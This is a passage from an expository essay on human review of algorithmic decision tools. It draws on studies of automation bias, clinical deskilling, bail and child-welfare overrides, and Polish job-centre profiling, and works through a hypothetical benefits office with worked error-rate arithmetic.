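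The equivalent in a benefits office is knowing which data the tool has used, how recent they are, where the threshold lies and how often the tool is currently wrong. Suppose a bank stops sending the descriptions that accompany payments. Loan repayments, gifts and wages now all reach the tool as unexplained deposits, and it flags more eligible people. An official might understand every file he examines and still not realise that the flags have become less reliable. Someone who knows about the fault from a staff email might still misread an individual file.

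### Four ways in which automation weakens awareness

People monitor less when a machine is also monitoring, as Skitka's omission errors suggested. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) examined how people's checking changes over time. They trained 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When a fault occurred, the students had to find its cause and order the right repair, while also recording carbon dioxide levels and responding to an icon. A quarter worked manually throughout. The others had an aid that diagnosed the fault, and for some it also recommended actions or carried them out once the student agreed.

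Each reading was hidden until the student clicked on it, so the researchers could log what each student checked. They had warned the students to verify every diagnosis. The aid was right 18 times in a row, and over that period its users opened fewer of the readings relevant to a diagnosis, though they still opened an average of about 93.5% of those strictly necessary. When the aid then gave a wrong diagnosis, 18 of its 42 users accepted it. Of the 14 students working manually, 13 identified the same fault correctly.

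Eleven of those 18 had opened every reading needed to show that the aid was wrong. They spent less time on each reading than the students who caught the error, and no more than they had spent when the aid was right. One possible cause is what Manzey and colleagues call "looking-but-not-seeing", in which a person views the contradictory information without properly processing it. Others may have understood the contradiction and discounted it, which the click record cannot rule out. An office that checks its logs to confirm that officials opened the required bank statements would not detect either problem.

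One explanation for this is passive processing. Someone who has to find the cause of a fault forms a guess, looks for a reading that would confirm it and revises the guess if the reading doesn't fit. If they are given a diagnosis instead, they only have to decide whether it seems acceptable. They may see the same facts on the screen, but they understand them less well because they have done less with them.

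Endsley and Kiris tested this in a 1995 experiment. Participants made navigation decisions either manually or with an expert system, a program that applies rules to reach a recommendation. At its four levels of control, the system recommended a choice, acted if the person consented, acted unless the person vetoed, or acted alone. When the system later failed, people who had been out of the loop took longer to decide for themselves, and their slower decisions were associated with lower awareness. The loss of awareness was greatest under full automation and smaller where people had kept some control. People still perceived the basic facts but understood the situation less well. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing, since people who had stopped watching should have missed the facts as well. Manzey and colleagues cite the experiment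 as evidence for keeping people partly involved.

Automation can also remove the feedback that a person gets from doing a task by hand. Norman, in *The "Problem" of Automation*, blames inadequate feedback rather than automation itself. In his view, machines had become intelligent enough to take over work from people but not to handle every abnormal situation. They performed well under normal conditions but gave the people in charge too little information to cope when conditions exceeded the machines' abilities.

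If Norman is right, designers can automate a good deal without leaving people ignorant. A benefits tool could show that it recommends refusal because of two unexplained deposits. The official would then know what to ask the claimant and where the tool is weak, which he couldn't learn from the recommendation alone. But better feedback does not remove the difficulty that Manzey and colleagues found, because their students had the contradictory readings in front of them.

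Loss of practice weakens situational awareness more slowly. Bainbridge argued that operators lose both manual skill and working knowledge when a machine does the job. An official who no longer calculates people's incomes will eventually find it harder to recognise an implausible figure, because he may perceive the number but lack the experience to question it.

### Whether more automation makes failures worse

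If doing less of a task weakens people's awareness of it, then the more a machine does for them, the worse they should cope when it fails. Researchers call this the "lumberjack effect", after the saying that taller trees fall harder. Designers need to judge how much of a task they can automate before the losses during failures outweigh the gains when the system works.

In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber had 30 people control a simulated, constantly changing task at different levels of automation. According to Endsley's summary of this line of research, people performed better under normal conditions when a machine carried out actions for them, and worse when it helped to generate options, as decision support systems do. They recovered most slowly from a failure when they had been queuing tasks in advance for the machine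 to carry out. People can therefore be badly out of the loop even when they make every choice, if they make those choices long before the machine acts.

The spacecraft experiment only partly supports the lumberjack effect. Users of the most automated aid found faults in 20.9 seconds on average, compared with about 28 seconds for users of the other two aids, and kept oxygen closer to its target. When Manzey and colleagues then removed all the aids, users of the two simpler ones controlled the oxygen better than they had at the start, presumably through practice, while users of the most automated aid did slightly worse. However, their ability to diagnose faults did not suffer. They also didn't accept the wrong diagnosis more often than the others. Five of them did, compared with six and seven users of the simpler aids, in groups of only 14 people each.

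*Human performance consequences of stages and levels of automation* (Onnasch and three colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall, but situational awareness declined, as did performance when the automation failed. These losses were most likely when automation went from analysing information to selecting an action. In a benefits office, this is roughly the difference between software that lists unexplained deposits and software that recommends a refusal. The meta-analysis summarised patterns of statistical significance, so it gives no reliable figure for how much awareness an office would lose by moving from the first kind of software to the second.

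Jamieson and Skraaning disputed whether the trade-off occurs outside simple laboratory tasks. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) reports their realistic process-control experiment, in which the predicted pattern did not appear. Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. They objected to the choice of automation, how the experimenters assessed awareness and the lack of a measure of routine performance, and suspected that the experiment was too small to detect the effect. They also pointed out that the operators' own ratings fitted the predicted pattern.

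Endsley's position is closer to that of Wickens and Onnasch. In later work she described an "automation conundrum", in which the more automation a system has and the more reliable it is, the less likely its operators are to know what they need to know when they have to take over. The disagreement is partly about how professionals differ from laboratory subjects. Students who learned a simulation the day before have only the display, while experienced operators have years of knowledge and colleagues beside them, which could protect them from the losses that laboratory experiments find. This difference is a reason to distrust any precise prediction from the laboratory about a particular workplace, but it does not establish that professionals notice when their tools go wrong.

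### Physicians and a failing system

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. An AI system, described to them as 96% accurate, gave a recommendation for each sound. The recordings came in four blocks of ten, and the researchers edited the recommendations so that the system was right on 90% of the first block, 60% of the second, 50% of the third and none of the fourth. In the last block, they also paired each sound with the visual trace of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

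Half the participants saw the recommendation before they heard the sound. The others had to listen and record their own judgement first, and could change it after seeing the recommendation. Designers call this second procedure cognitive forcing and hope it makes people think before a machine influences them.

Accuracy with the system fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, when the system was always wrong and guessing would have produced 50%. Participants who judged each trace before seeing the advice did not become less accurate in their unaided judgements as the experiment went on, even with the mismatched traces. Their accuracy fell after they saw the advice, which suggests that the advice caused the decline, rather than harder recordings or fatigue.

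Schlicker and colleagues had predicted that judging first would help, but they found no benefit. In the last block, participants who judged first were right on 52% of recordings, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. With 24 people in each group and widely spread scores, chance could plausibly produce a gap of that size, so the result does not establish that judging first does harm.

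Few participants realised that the system had become less reliable. After the experiment, six of the 48 mentioned the decline without prompting, and 18 reported it when the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed. Although the system had just been wrong ten times in a row, average trust in it fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, which left it at "neutral".

The participants had some reason to doubt themselves at first. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time unaided and believes that the system is right 96% of the time, and that their errors are unrelated. If they disagree about one recording, she should think the system is six times as likely to be right as she is, so deferring is sensible. But under the same assumptions, they should disagree on only about two recordings in ten. If the system is in fact always wrong, they disagree whenever she is right,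 which is eight times in ten. She could therefore detect the fault by counting disagreements, though not from any single one.

Participants who recorded their own judgements first could compare them with the system's, but they were no more likely than the others to notice the decline. Their confidence in their first judgements fell, although those judgements were as accurate as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that physicians questioned themselves rather than the system because of its advertised accuracy. An official who always sees the recommendation first is in an even weaker position, because he forms no independent judgement to compare with it.

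In the experiment, the system's accuracy fell from 90% to zero over 40 cases, always in the same order. A real system would probably deteriorate less sharply. Nearly half the participants had no professional experience, although experience did not affect the results, and none of them could examine a patient or consult a chart. A hospital physician would have more ways to catch a wrong recommendation, but would also have more to do.

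### Skill loss in colonoscopy

The heart-sound experiment lasted a single session, too short for anyone to lose skill. Evidence on what happens over months comes mainly from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. A standard measure of doctors' performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

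Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. As part of a trial, the centres used the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

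Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination did not change.

Nobody assigned the doctors at random to work with or without exposure to AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. Budzyń and colleagues identify one possible factor as the number of examinations, which rose from 795 to 1,382 after Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, freeing the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they could not check whether the doctors had begun to hurry. The centres with the highest detection rates beforehand also had the largest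 falls, which can happen by chance when a normal period follows an unusually good one.

Examinations that used AI had a detection rate of 25.3%, higher than the unaided rate in the same months but lower than the unaided rate before the system arrived. If the doctors had become worse, the software may have made up for half of the loss. But busier clinics or different patients could have produced similar figures by lowering detection both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues argue that if AI makes doctors worse on days without it, a trial that compares days with and without AI will exaggerate its benefit.

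A Norwegian trial found no decline in doctors' polyp detection after they stopped using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through about 5,000 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of an AI system. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a measure that does not depend on laboratory results.

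| Phase | Six experienced doctors | Seven less experienced doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| With AI | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| After AI | 27.2% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they used the system. After the system was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting level. For the experienced doctors, who are the better comparison with those in Poland, the results still don't rule out a fall of about five points.

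Pedersen and colleagues stress that the two studies addressed different questions. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The Polish decline may therefore have been temporary. A doctor who is used to seeing a box around every suspicious spot may search less actively on a day without boxes, then return to her old habits once the system is removed. The decline would then reflect reduced monitoring rather than lost skill. An institution can reverse a habit more quickly than it can retrain its staff, but patients examined in the meantime would face the same risk of a missed growth either way.

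Training with AI might even help beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) linked it to better results in trainees' later examinations, although the study was retrospective and included only six endoscopists. A system that points out what trainees missed may give them experience they would not otherwise have had. This is less likely where a system gives only a verdict, as in the benefits office.

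Expertise also affects how well people resist wrong advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI product. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. Experience offered some protection, but even the most experienced readers got most of those cases wrong. An institution that lets its staff's expertise decline would weaken this already limited protection.

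### Where the cockpit is a poor model for the office

Pilots and plant operators follow one process as it develops. What a pilot learned five minutes ago helps her interpret what she sees now, and if she loses track, her understanding gradually becomes less accurate. An official deals with separate cases, and understanding one claimant's finances doesn't help him understand the next claimant's. He starts again with each file, and if he relies on the summary, he may never form his own understanding of the case. Researchers also measure how long an operator takes to regain control after a failure. That measure has no clear counterpart here, because the benefits tool can keep producing wrong recommendations without the official ever having to take over.

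The tool's reliability is the one thing that continues from file to file, but an official has little chance of tracking it. Suppose he handles 500 files a month, the tool gets 5% of them wrong, and he notices one in five of its errors. He then catches five errors a month. If the error rate triples, he catches 15, spread over 20 working days among hundreds of correct recommendations, and he might easily put the increase down to a bad month. Across all 20 officials, the errors caught would rise from five a day to 15, and anyone who pooled their reports would see the change within days. Similarly, Schlicker and colleagues think hospitals and developers may be better placed than a busy physician to detect a malfunction.

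Feedback arrives too late to help the individual official. Suppose one in ten of the 300 people whom the office wrongly refuses each month appeals, and an appeal takes six months. The 20 officials would then receive 30 corrections a month, an average of 1.5 each. If the tool became less accurate today, the first corrections of the resulting errors would arrive in six months. By then the officials would probably have forgotten what they looked at and why they agreed with the tool.

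Some errors never become visible. A judge finds out if a defendant she released fails to appear, but she cannot find out whether one she detained would have appeared. She therefore learns from only one kind of mistake, and may become more cautious without becoming more accurate. Officials have the same problem when nobody appeals a wrongful refusal.

Unlike a pilot, the official can put a file aside and telephone the claimant, but at 25 files a day he has less than 20 minutes for each.

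## Whether human overrides improve decisions

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a formula that predicts whether a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Suppose the formula gives a 90% chance, but an observer knows that the professor has just broken his leg. Any sensible observer would override the formula, because broken legs are too rare for it to include but decisive when they occur.

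The case for human review depends on facts like the brother's loan in the benefits office, which would have left no doubt about the right decision had it been known. Most of the context a person can add is weaker. If the observer knows only that the professor looked tired at lunch, the chance that he will go out falls somewhat below 90%, but the best prediction is still that he will go. The formula puts the odds of his going out at nine to one, so an observation should reverse the prediction only if it is more than nine times as common on evenings when he stays at home as on evenings when he goes out.

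The same test applies to claims. Of the office's 1,100 flagged claims, 800 are rightly flagged and 300 wrongly, so a fact justifies an override if it is more than about 2.7 times as common in the wrongly flagged files. On the figures used earlier, a bank entry reading "loan repayment" is 12 times as common, which is more than enough. Refusing an unflagged claim requires much stronger evidence. The tool is right about 8,700 of the unflagged claims and wrong about 200, so the fact must be more than 43 times as common among ineligible claimants. An official's impression that someone sounded evasive is very unlikely to be strong enough. Both calculations assume that paying an ineligible claim is as bad as refusing an eligible one.

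The usual reply to Meehl's broken-leg example is that people treat ordinary facts as exceptional and depart from the formula when they should have followed it. Meehl's book covered about 20 comparisons between clinicians' judgement and statistical methods, and the statistical method did at least as well in every one. Aegisdottir, Cook and colleagues (2006) later reviewed 67 studies of predictions by mental health practitioners. In the most rigorous group of studies, statistical methods were 13% more accurate.

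Those comparisons set a person against a formula. An official with decision support has both his own judgment and the tool's answer, and could in principle accept that answer except when he knows a fact that the tool leaves out and that should change the prediction. Whether he improves on the tool depends on how well he picks the exceptions.

### The arithmetic of review

Let e be the share of the tool's outputs that are wrong, d the share of those errors that a reviewer corrects, and f the share of correct outputs that he wrongly reverses. Then

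error rate after review = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f.

The errors he leaves in place make up e(1 − d), and the errors he adds make up (1 − e)f.

In the benefits office, 5% of recommendations are wrong (e). Suppose officials reverse 30% of the wrong recommendations (d) and 2% of the correct ones (f). Out of 10,000 recommendations, they correct 150 of the 500 errors but create 190 new ones by reversing correct recommendations. Accuracy falls from 95% to 94.6%, even though officials are 15 times as likely to reverse a wrong recommendation as a correct one.

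Review breaks even when reviewers correct as many errors as they introduce, or ed = (1 − e)f, where e is the tool's error rate, d is the share of its errors that reviewers correct, and f is the share of its correct outputs that they make wrong. If e is 5% and d is 30%, review breaks even when f is about 1.6%. A tool with that error rate is right 19 times as often as it is wrong, so review reduces errors only if d is more than 19 times f. For a tool that is right 99.5% of the time, d has to be more than 199 times f. As tools improve, reviewers have to become much better at telling errors from correct outputs just to avoid making decisions worse.

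When only two decisions are possible, overrides raise accuracy if more than half of them are right. The officials here make 340 overrides, of which 150 (44%) are right, so their overrides lower accuracy. A manager who knows only that the officials override 3.4% of recommendations cannot tell whether the overrides help. Urging the officials to trust the tool less may not help, since they would probably reverse more right recommendations along with more wrong ones.

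The total also hides a large difference between flagged and unflagged claims. If d and f are the same for both, the month looks like this:

| | Flagged claims | Unflagged claims | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,100 | 8,900 | 10,000 |
| Tool's errors | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Errors corrected | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Errors created | 16 | 174 | 190 |
| Errors after review | 226 | 314 | 540 |

Reviewing the flagged claims removes far more errors than it adds, while reviewing the unflagged claims does the opposite. If the same officials reviewed only the flagged claims, the office would make 426 errors and its accuracy would rise to 95.7%.

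These totals count a wrongful refusal and an improper payment as equally bad. Few people would agree with that, and people who weigh the two errors differently can disagree about whether officials should override even if they accept every number in the table. Suppose the officials become more generous with flagged claims, so that they still correct 90 wrongful refusals but now also pay 120 people who don't qualify. Accuracy falls because they add 30 more errors than they remove, but the review is still worthwhile if a wrongful refusal does more than 1.33 times as much harm as an improper payment (120 ÷ 90). For unflagged claims, officials stop 60 improper payments and wrongly refuse 174 people, which is worthwhile only if an improper payment is at least 2.9 times as bad as a wrongful refusal (174 ÷ 60).

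### Bail judges

Institutions often cannot tell which overrides were right, since nobody learns how a detained defendant would have behaved. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) worked around this problem using records from a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. Bail judges there receive a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain. By law they may consider only the risk of misconduct before trial, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, so researchers can judge their overrides by a single standard.

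The records cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 18% of all recommendations, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain.

A judge may override the tool because she is more lenient than its designers, and such an override doesn't show how well she predicts misconduct. Angelova and colleagues therefore held each judge's release rate fixed. For a judge who released 80 of every 100 defendants, they asked how much misconduct would have followed if she had released the 80 with the lowest risk scores instead. She had detained some of those 80, so the researchers had to estimate how they would have behaved. They could do this because the court's rota assigned judges to defendants more or less by chance, so different judges saw similar people. Some judges released nearly everyone with a low score, and their cases show roughly how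 that whole group behaves. The researchers extended the trend across judges to estimate the misconduct if everyone in the group were released.

At the same release rates, the judges' choices led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the tool's ranking would have, a 15% increase relative to the average. About 90% of the judges did worse than the tool, and nearly 70% did no better than they would have by overriding it at random. The remaining 10% outperformed the tool in both accuracy and fairness.

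The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They also had similar years of experience, although far fewer had worked in law enforcement. The two groups seem to have differed in how they used facts the tool lacked. Angelova and colleagues built a statistical model that predicted the judges' release decisions using only information the tool had. The better judges outperformed this model, so the other facts they considered must have improved their decisions. The weaker judges did worse than the model, so whatever else they took into account made their decisions worse. In a survey, the weaker judges gave much more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

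These judges had few opportunities to discover a decisive fact that the algorithm lacked. They usually decided before the hearing, from a written report, without having spoken to the defendant or a lawyer. The hearing took place by video and generally lasted less than five minutes. The results may therefore not apply to judges who question defendants and hear arguments. They also depend on the estimates for detained people, although these changed little when the researchers used other methods. New arrests are an imperfect measure of new offences, since they partly reflect where police look, but the results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates.

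Following the tool more closely does not necessarily improve outcomes either. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Misconduct changed little, and release decisions returned to normal soon afterwards.

### Child welfare and racial disparities

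Staff at the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether a call alleging abuse or neglect warrants an investigation. A tool condenses hundreds of items of administrative data into one risk score, and guidelines strongly encourage staff to investigate the highest-scoring cases. In addition to the score, staff know what the caller said and can open the underlying records.

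In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied a period when the software was miscalculating some of its inputs, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it misstated the risk, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. *The State of AI Ethics Report* (October 2020) attributes this to staff's access to the correct child welfare history in the county's data systems. Staff also used their experience and outside information to investigate some families with low scores.

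This is good evidence that staff can tell wrong scores from right ones (in the terms above, that d was larger than f). It does not show that their overrides raised overall accuracy, which requires d to exceed f by a wide enough margin. The errors were also relatively easy to catch, because staff could compare a miscalculated score with the records it came from. That comparison would not reveal a problem with a score that summarised the records correctly but still predicted badly.

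Cheng and colleagues (2022) later studied fairness at the same hotline. According to Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, the study's main result was that staff narrowed the gap between investigation rates for Black and white children from 20% under the algorithm alone to 9%. Whether this made the decisions better depends on what happened to the children, which these percentages don't measure. If the tool was recommending needless investigations of Black families, the staff spared those families an intrusion. If some of the cases they screened out involved real danger, narrowing the gap left those children at greater risk.

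Overrides widened the racial disparity in Kentucky but narrowed it in Allegheny County. Albright examined a Kentucky bail reform that set a default decision based on the risk score. According to Lee and colleagues, she found that judges departed from the default to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. Together, the Kentucky and Allegheny County results don't support a general claim that human review makes algorithms fairer or less fair.

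Some overrides also serve aims that the score leaves out. Lee and colleagues describe a study by Stevenson and Doleac of felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges received risk scores but were often lenient with young defendants who scored high. Youth raises the risk of reoffending, but many people think it also reduces blame. A judge who gives a 19-year-old a shorter sentence may therefore agree with the prediction. Counting that override as an error assumes that only risk matters, which is true of bail in the city Angelova and colleagues studied but not of sentencing.

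### Doctors, hiring managers and admissions officers

Radiologists are a useful comparison because they have expertise that bail judges may lack. Agarwal and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists an algorithm's predictions. According to Angelova and colleagues' summary of the experiment, the predictions did not make correct decisions more likely on average unless the radiologists also received contextual information. One plausible reason is that an image gives the radiologist and the algorithm largely the same evidence, while the patient's history gives the radiologist information that the image does not contain.

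Other professionals do not seem to override well either. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, in which hiring managers who often overrode a recommendation hired worse employees overall. They also cite Abaluck and colleagues (2021), who studied physicians' departures from the guidelines for treating atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Measurable differences between patients did not justify most of these departures, and many physicians did no better than chance. However, Finkelstein and colleagues (2022) found that physicians and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other people do. Physicians presumably want the best treatment for their own families, so some departures may reflect real knowledge, though they may also reflect overconfidence.

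Schechtman and colleagues estimated that student advisers at Georgia State University plausibly chose about two-thirds of their interventions using context that the algorithm lacked. Lee and colleagues, who report this estimate, add that the advisers' style also affected how students fared.

Lee and colleagues tested whether experts using a real system defer to its scores. During the 2021–22 admissions cycle at a selective American university, officers reviewed 19,545 applications alongside a score from 1 to 10 that reflected the predicted chance of admission. The researchers had built two models with similar overall accuracy, trained on slightly different historical data. The models gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants. For each application, officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random. If officers were deferring to the scores, applicants shown with the higher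 of their two scores should have been admitted more often. The researchers found no meaningful difference on average, even where the two models disagreed substantially.

The officers thus protected applicants from an arbitrary feature of the software. They had essays, recommendation letters and background information that the models lacked, and the university did not use the score as a cutoff at any stage, which may explain this. But they may instead have paid little attention to the score, in which case they would have ignored a useful one just as readily. The experiment cannot show whether their decisions were good, because there is no agreed standard for whom a university should admit.

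Similarly, Imai and colleagues found in a randomised trial that giving judges a risk score for bail decisions had little overall effect on their decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. An institution may find that neither a decision tool nor the person kept to correct it has much effect on its decisions.

### People and machines together

In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI system did better than people working alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the system. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision. Combining the two tended to produce a gain when people were more accurate than the system, but tended to produce worse results than the system alone when the system was more accurate.

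One possible reason is that a reviewer who is better at the task than the system is more likely to recognise its mistakes and has more of them to correct. When the system is better than the reviewer, there are fewer mistakes to find and more chances to change a correct answer to a wrong one.

Those experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI systems have since become much more accurate at many tasks. Human involvement does not guarantee better decisions, even if the person is more accurate than the system. In Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound experiment, wrong advice made participants less accurate even when their own first judgements were better than the system's.

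In an experiment by Sele and Chugunova that Lee and colleagues describe, people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. Cases that are hard for an algorithm may also be hard for the person checking it, who then has no clear idea what a reasonable answer would be. A reviewer who corrects small errors but misses large ones could have a respectable value of d and still prevent little harm.

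Lee and colleagues describe laboratory experiments by Green and Chen in which risk scores changed how much weight people gave to risk compared with other considerations. Counting overrides would not reveal this effect, which could undermine a policy's aims even when people's predictions became more accurate. In a bail decision, for example, a judge must weigh the risk of misconduct against the defendant's liberty. The score describes only the risk, and she may come to treat risk as more important without ever disagreeing with the score.

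### Teachers correcting marks

These studies leave open whether experts would correct a machine's error if they could plainly see it. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw one student's exercise with five answers, each labelled correct or incorrect, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw four correct answers, so the fair mark was 8 and the suggestion was too harsh. Others saw only one correct answer, so the fair mark was 2 and the suggestion was too lenient. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the suggested mark came from either a colleague or an AI grader. Each teacher then gave their own mark.

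The table shows how far their marks were from the fair mark on average:

| Suggested mark | From a colleague | From an AI grader | Difference after adjustment (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 points | 1.58 points | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 1.93 points | 1.81 points | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

Teachers corrected harsh marks less when they thought an AI system, rather than a colleague, had given them, and the remaining error was 22% larger. For lenient marks, the source made no significant difference, but the interval is too wide to rule out a difference of similar size. The result for harsh marks contrasts with the Dutch experiments, which found no greater deference to algorithms than to human experts.

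Whether the suggested mark was labelled as an AI's or a colleague's mattered less than the error teachers left uncorrected in both cases. The suggested mark was always three points off. When a colleague's mark was too harsh, teachers corrected only a little over half of the error on average, although the answers were already marked correct or incorrect. They corrected even less of the error when the mark was too lenient, whatever its source. The AI label made harsh errors more likely to remain, but no more likely than lenient ones. Because every teacher saw a suggested mark, the experiment cannot show how much of the remaining error the suggestion caused. Some teachers may have disagreed that the number of correct answers determined the fair mark.

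Goulas and colleagues think teachers accepted harsh marks from the AI grader because they considered it competent and responsible. They estimate that perceived ability explains about 73% of the effect and perceived responsibility 47%, and these shares overlap. But teachers in the study on average rated the AI grader's ability below a colleague's, for harsh and lenient marks alike, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. The teachers also gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so they may have been justifying their choice.

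The effect appeared mainly among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or were confident with technology, although the differences between groups are uncertain. The results give no sign that familiarity with technology makes someone a better reviewer. Each teacher marked only one imaginary exercise, and they might have taken more care with a real pupil.

Several teachers said that an AI grader would not know about a pupil's illness, learning difficulties or family circumstances. All of this is relevant to human review, but only some of it suggests that the grader has misjudged the pupil's ability. An illness may mean that a poor exercise underestimates what a pupil can do, while a difficult home may instead be a reason to treat the pupil kindly, whatever the exercise deserves. Schools need to decide which of these considerations a mark should reflect before anyone can say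 whether a teacher's override improved it.

### When an override helps

Disagreement alone is a poor reason to override a more accurate tool. If an official is right on 85% of files by himself, the tool is right on 95%, and their errors are unrelated, the tool is right in 77% of their disagreements. If the same gaps in the bank records affect both, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the official will often agree with the tool when it is wrong.

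To improve on the tool's accuracy, an official needs information that the tool did not have and that strongly favours one answer. Suppose 1,000 of the month's 10,000 files contain a letter or contract that the tool cannot read, and officials can use it to decide correctly 99% of the time. At its usual 5% error rate, the tool gets 50 of these files wrong. If officials follow the document in those 1,000 files and the tool everywhere else, they make 10 errors instead of 50. The office's total errors fall from 500 to 460, and accuracy rises to 95.4%. The officials find only about a tenth of the tool's errors, compared with 30% in the earlier example, but they do better because they hardly ever reverse a correct recommendation.

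People can override selectively in this way only if they know which of their reasons are good, and they need feedback to learn that. The wrong feedback can make their decisions worse. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the weaker judges became much more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. The rate of misconduct among the people they released did not detectably change, so the experience did not appear to help them judge later defendants.

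A record of how all of a person's overrides turned out would be more informative, but it takes a long time to build up. In the benefits office, 44% of overrides were right, a little below the 50% needed to improve accuracy. Someone would have to investigate around 270 overrides to distinguish those two figures with reasonable confidence. The office makes 340 a month, so it could find out within a month whether its overrides were helping. An individual official makes about 17 a month and would need around 16 months. Even with more than three years of court records, Angelova and colleagues considered their estimates for individual judges too imprecise to identify reliably which ones outperformed the tool.

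## How workload, targets and blame make deferral routine

An official who has good grounds to doubt a recommendation may still sign it, because the office has made signing quick and safe. In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) examines the conditions under which people review recommendations, whereas most researchers look for the causes of over-reliance in human attention and judgement. Her study of Polish job centres identifies four kinds of influence on how well frontline staff oversee a system: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology.

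### Five minutes per person

Polish job centres had to use a computerised profiling tool from 2014 to 2019. A counsellor interviewed each unemployed person and entered the answers, and the software added up points and assigned one of three profiles. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, describe 24 questions, eight of which relied on registration data. Each answer earned between 0 and 8 points. Anyone with more than 59 points went into the third profile, for people with supposedly poor prospects of finding work. About a third of the unemployed were put in this profile, which in practice shut them out of most training and employment programmes.

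Counsellors were allowed to change the profile but did so in 0.58% of cases, according to ministry figures cited by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*.

The counsellors had very little time to do otherwise. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people for every counsellor. Interviews that December lasted an average of 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each of the 16 questions the counsellor had to fill in. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. Counsellors had to ask the questions and enter the answers in that time, which left almost none to consider whether the result made sense. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska suspect that counsellors did not ask some of the questions at all.

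Output targets make a shortage of time worse, because each override takes time from other cases. Suppose an override in the imaginary benefits office takes 45 minutes, including a phone call and a written justification. If an official with a target of 25 files a day overrides three recommendations, he has less than 16 minutes for each of the other 22, instead of about 19, and cannot check them as carefully for errors.

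The Polish reform tied extra money for job centres to performance indicators, and the centres could pay some of it to staff as bonuses. According to research that Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite, staff then gave programme places to the "more promising" clients. This is evidence that targets affected who received help, but it doesn't show that they discouraged overrides. Still, a counsellor would have gained little by moving a hard-to-place client out of the third profile, since the client would then have competed for places with people more likely to improve the centre's results.

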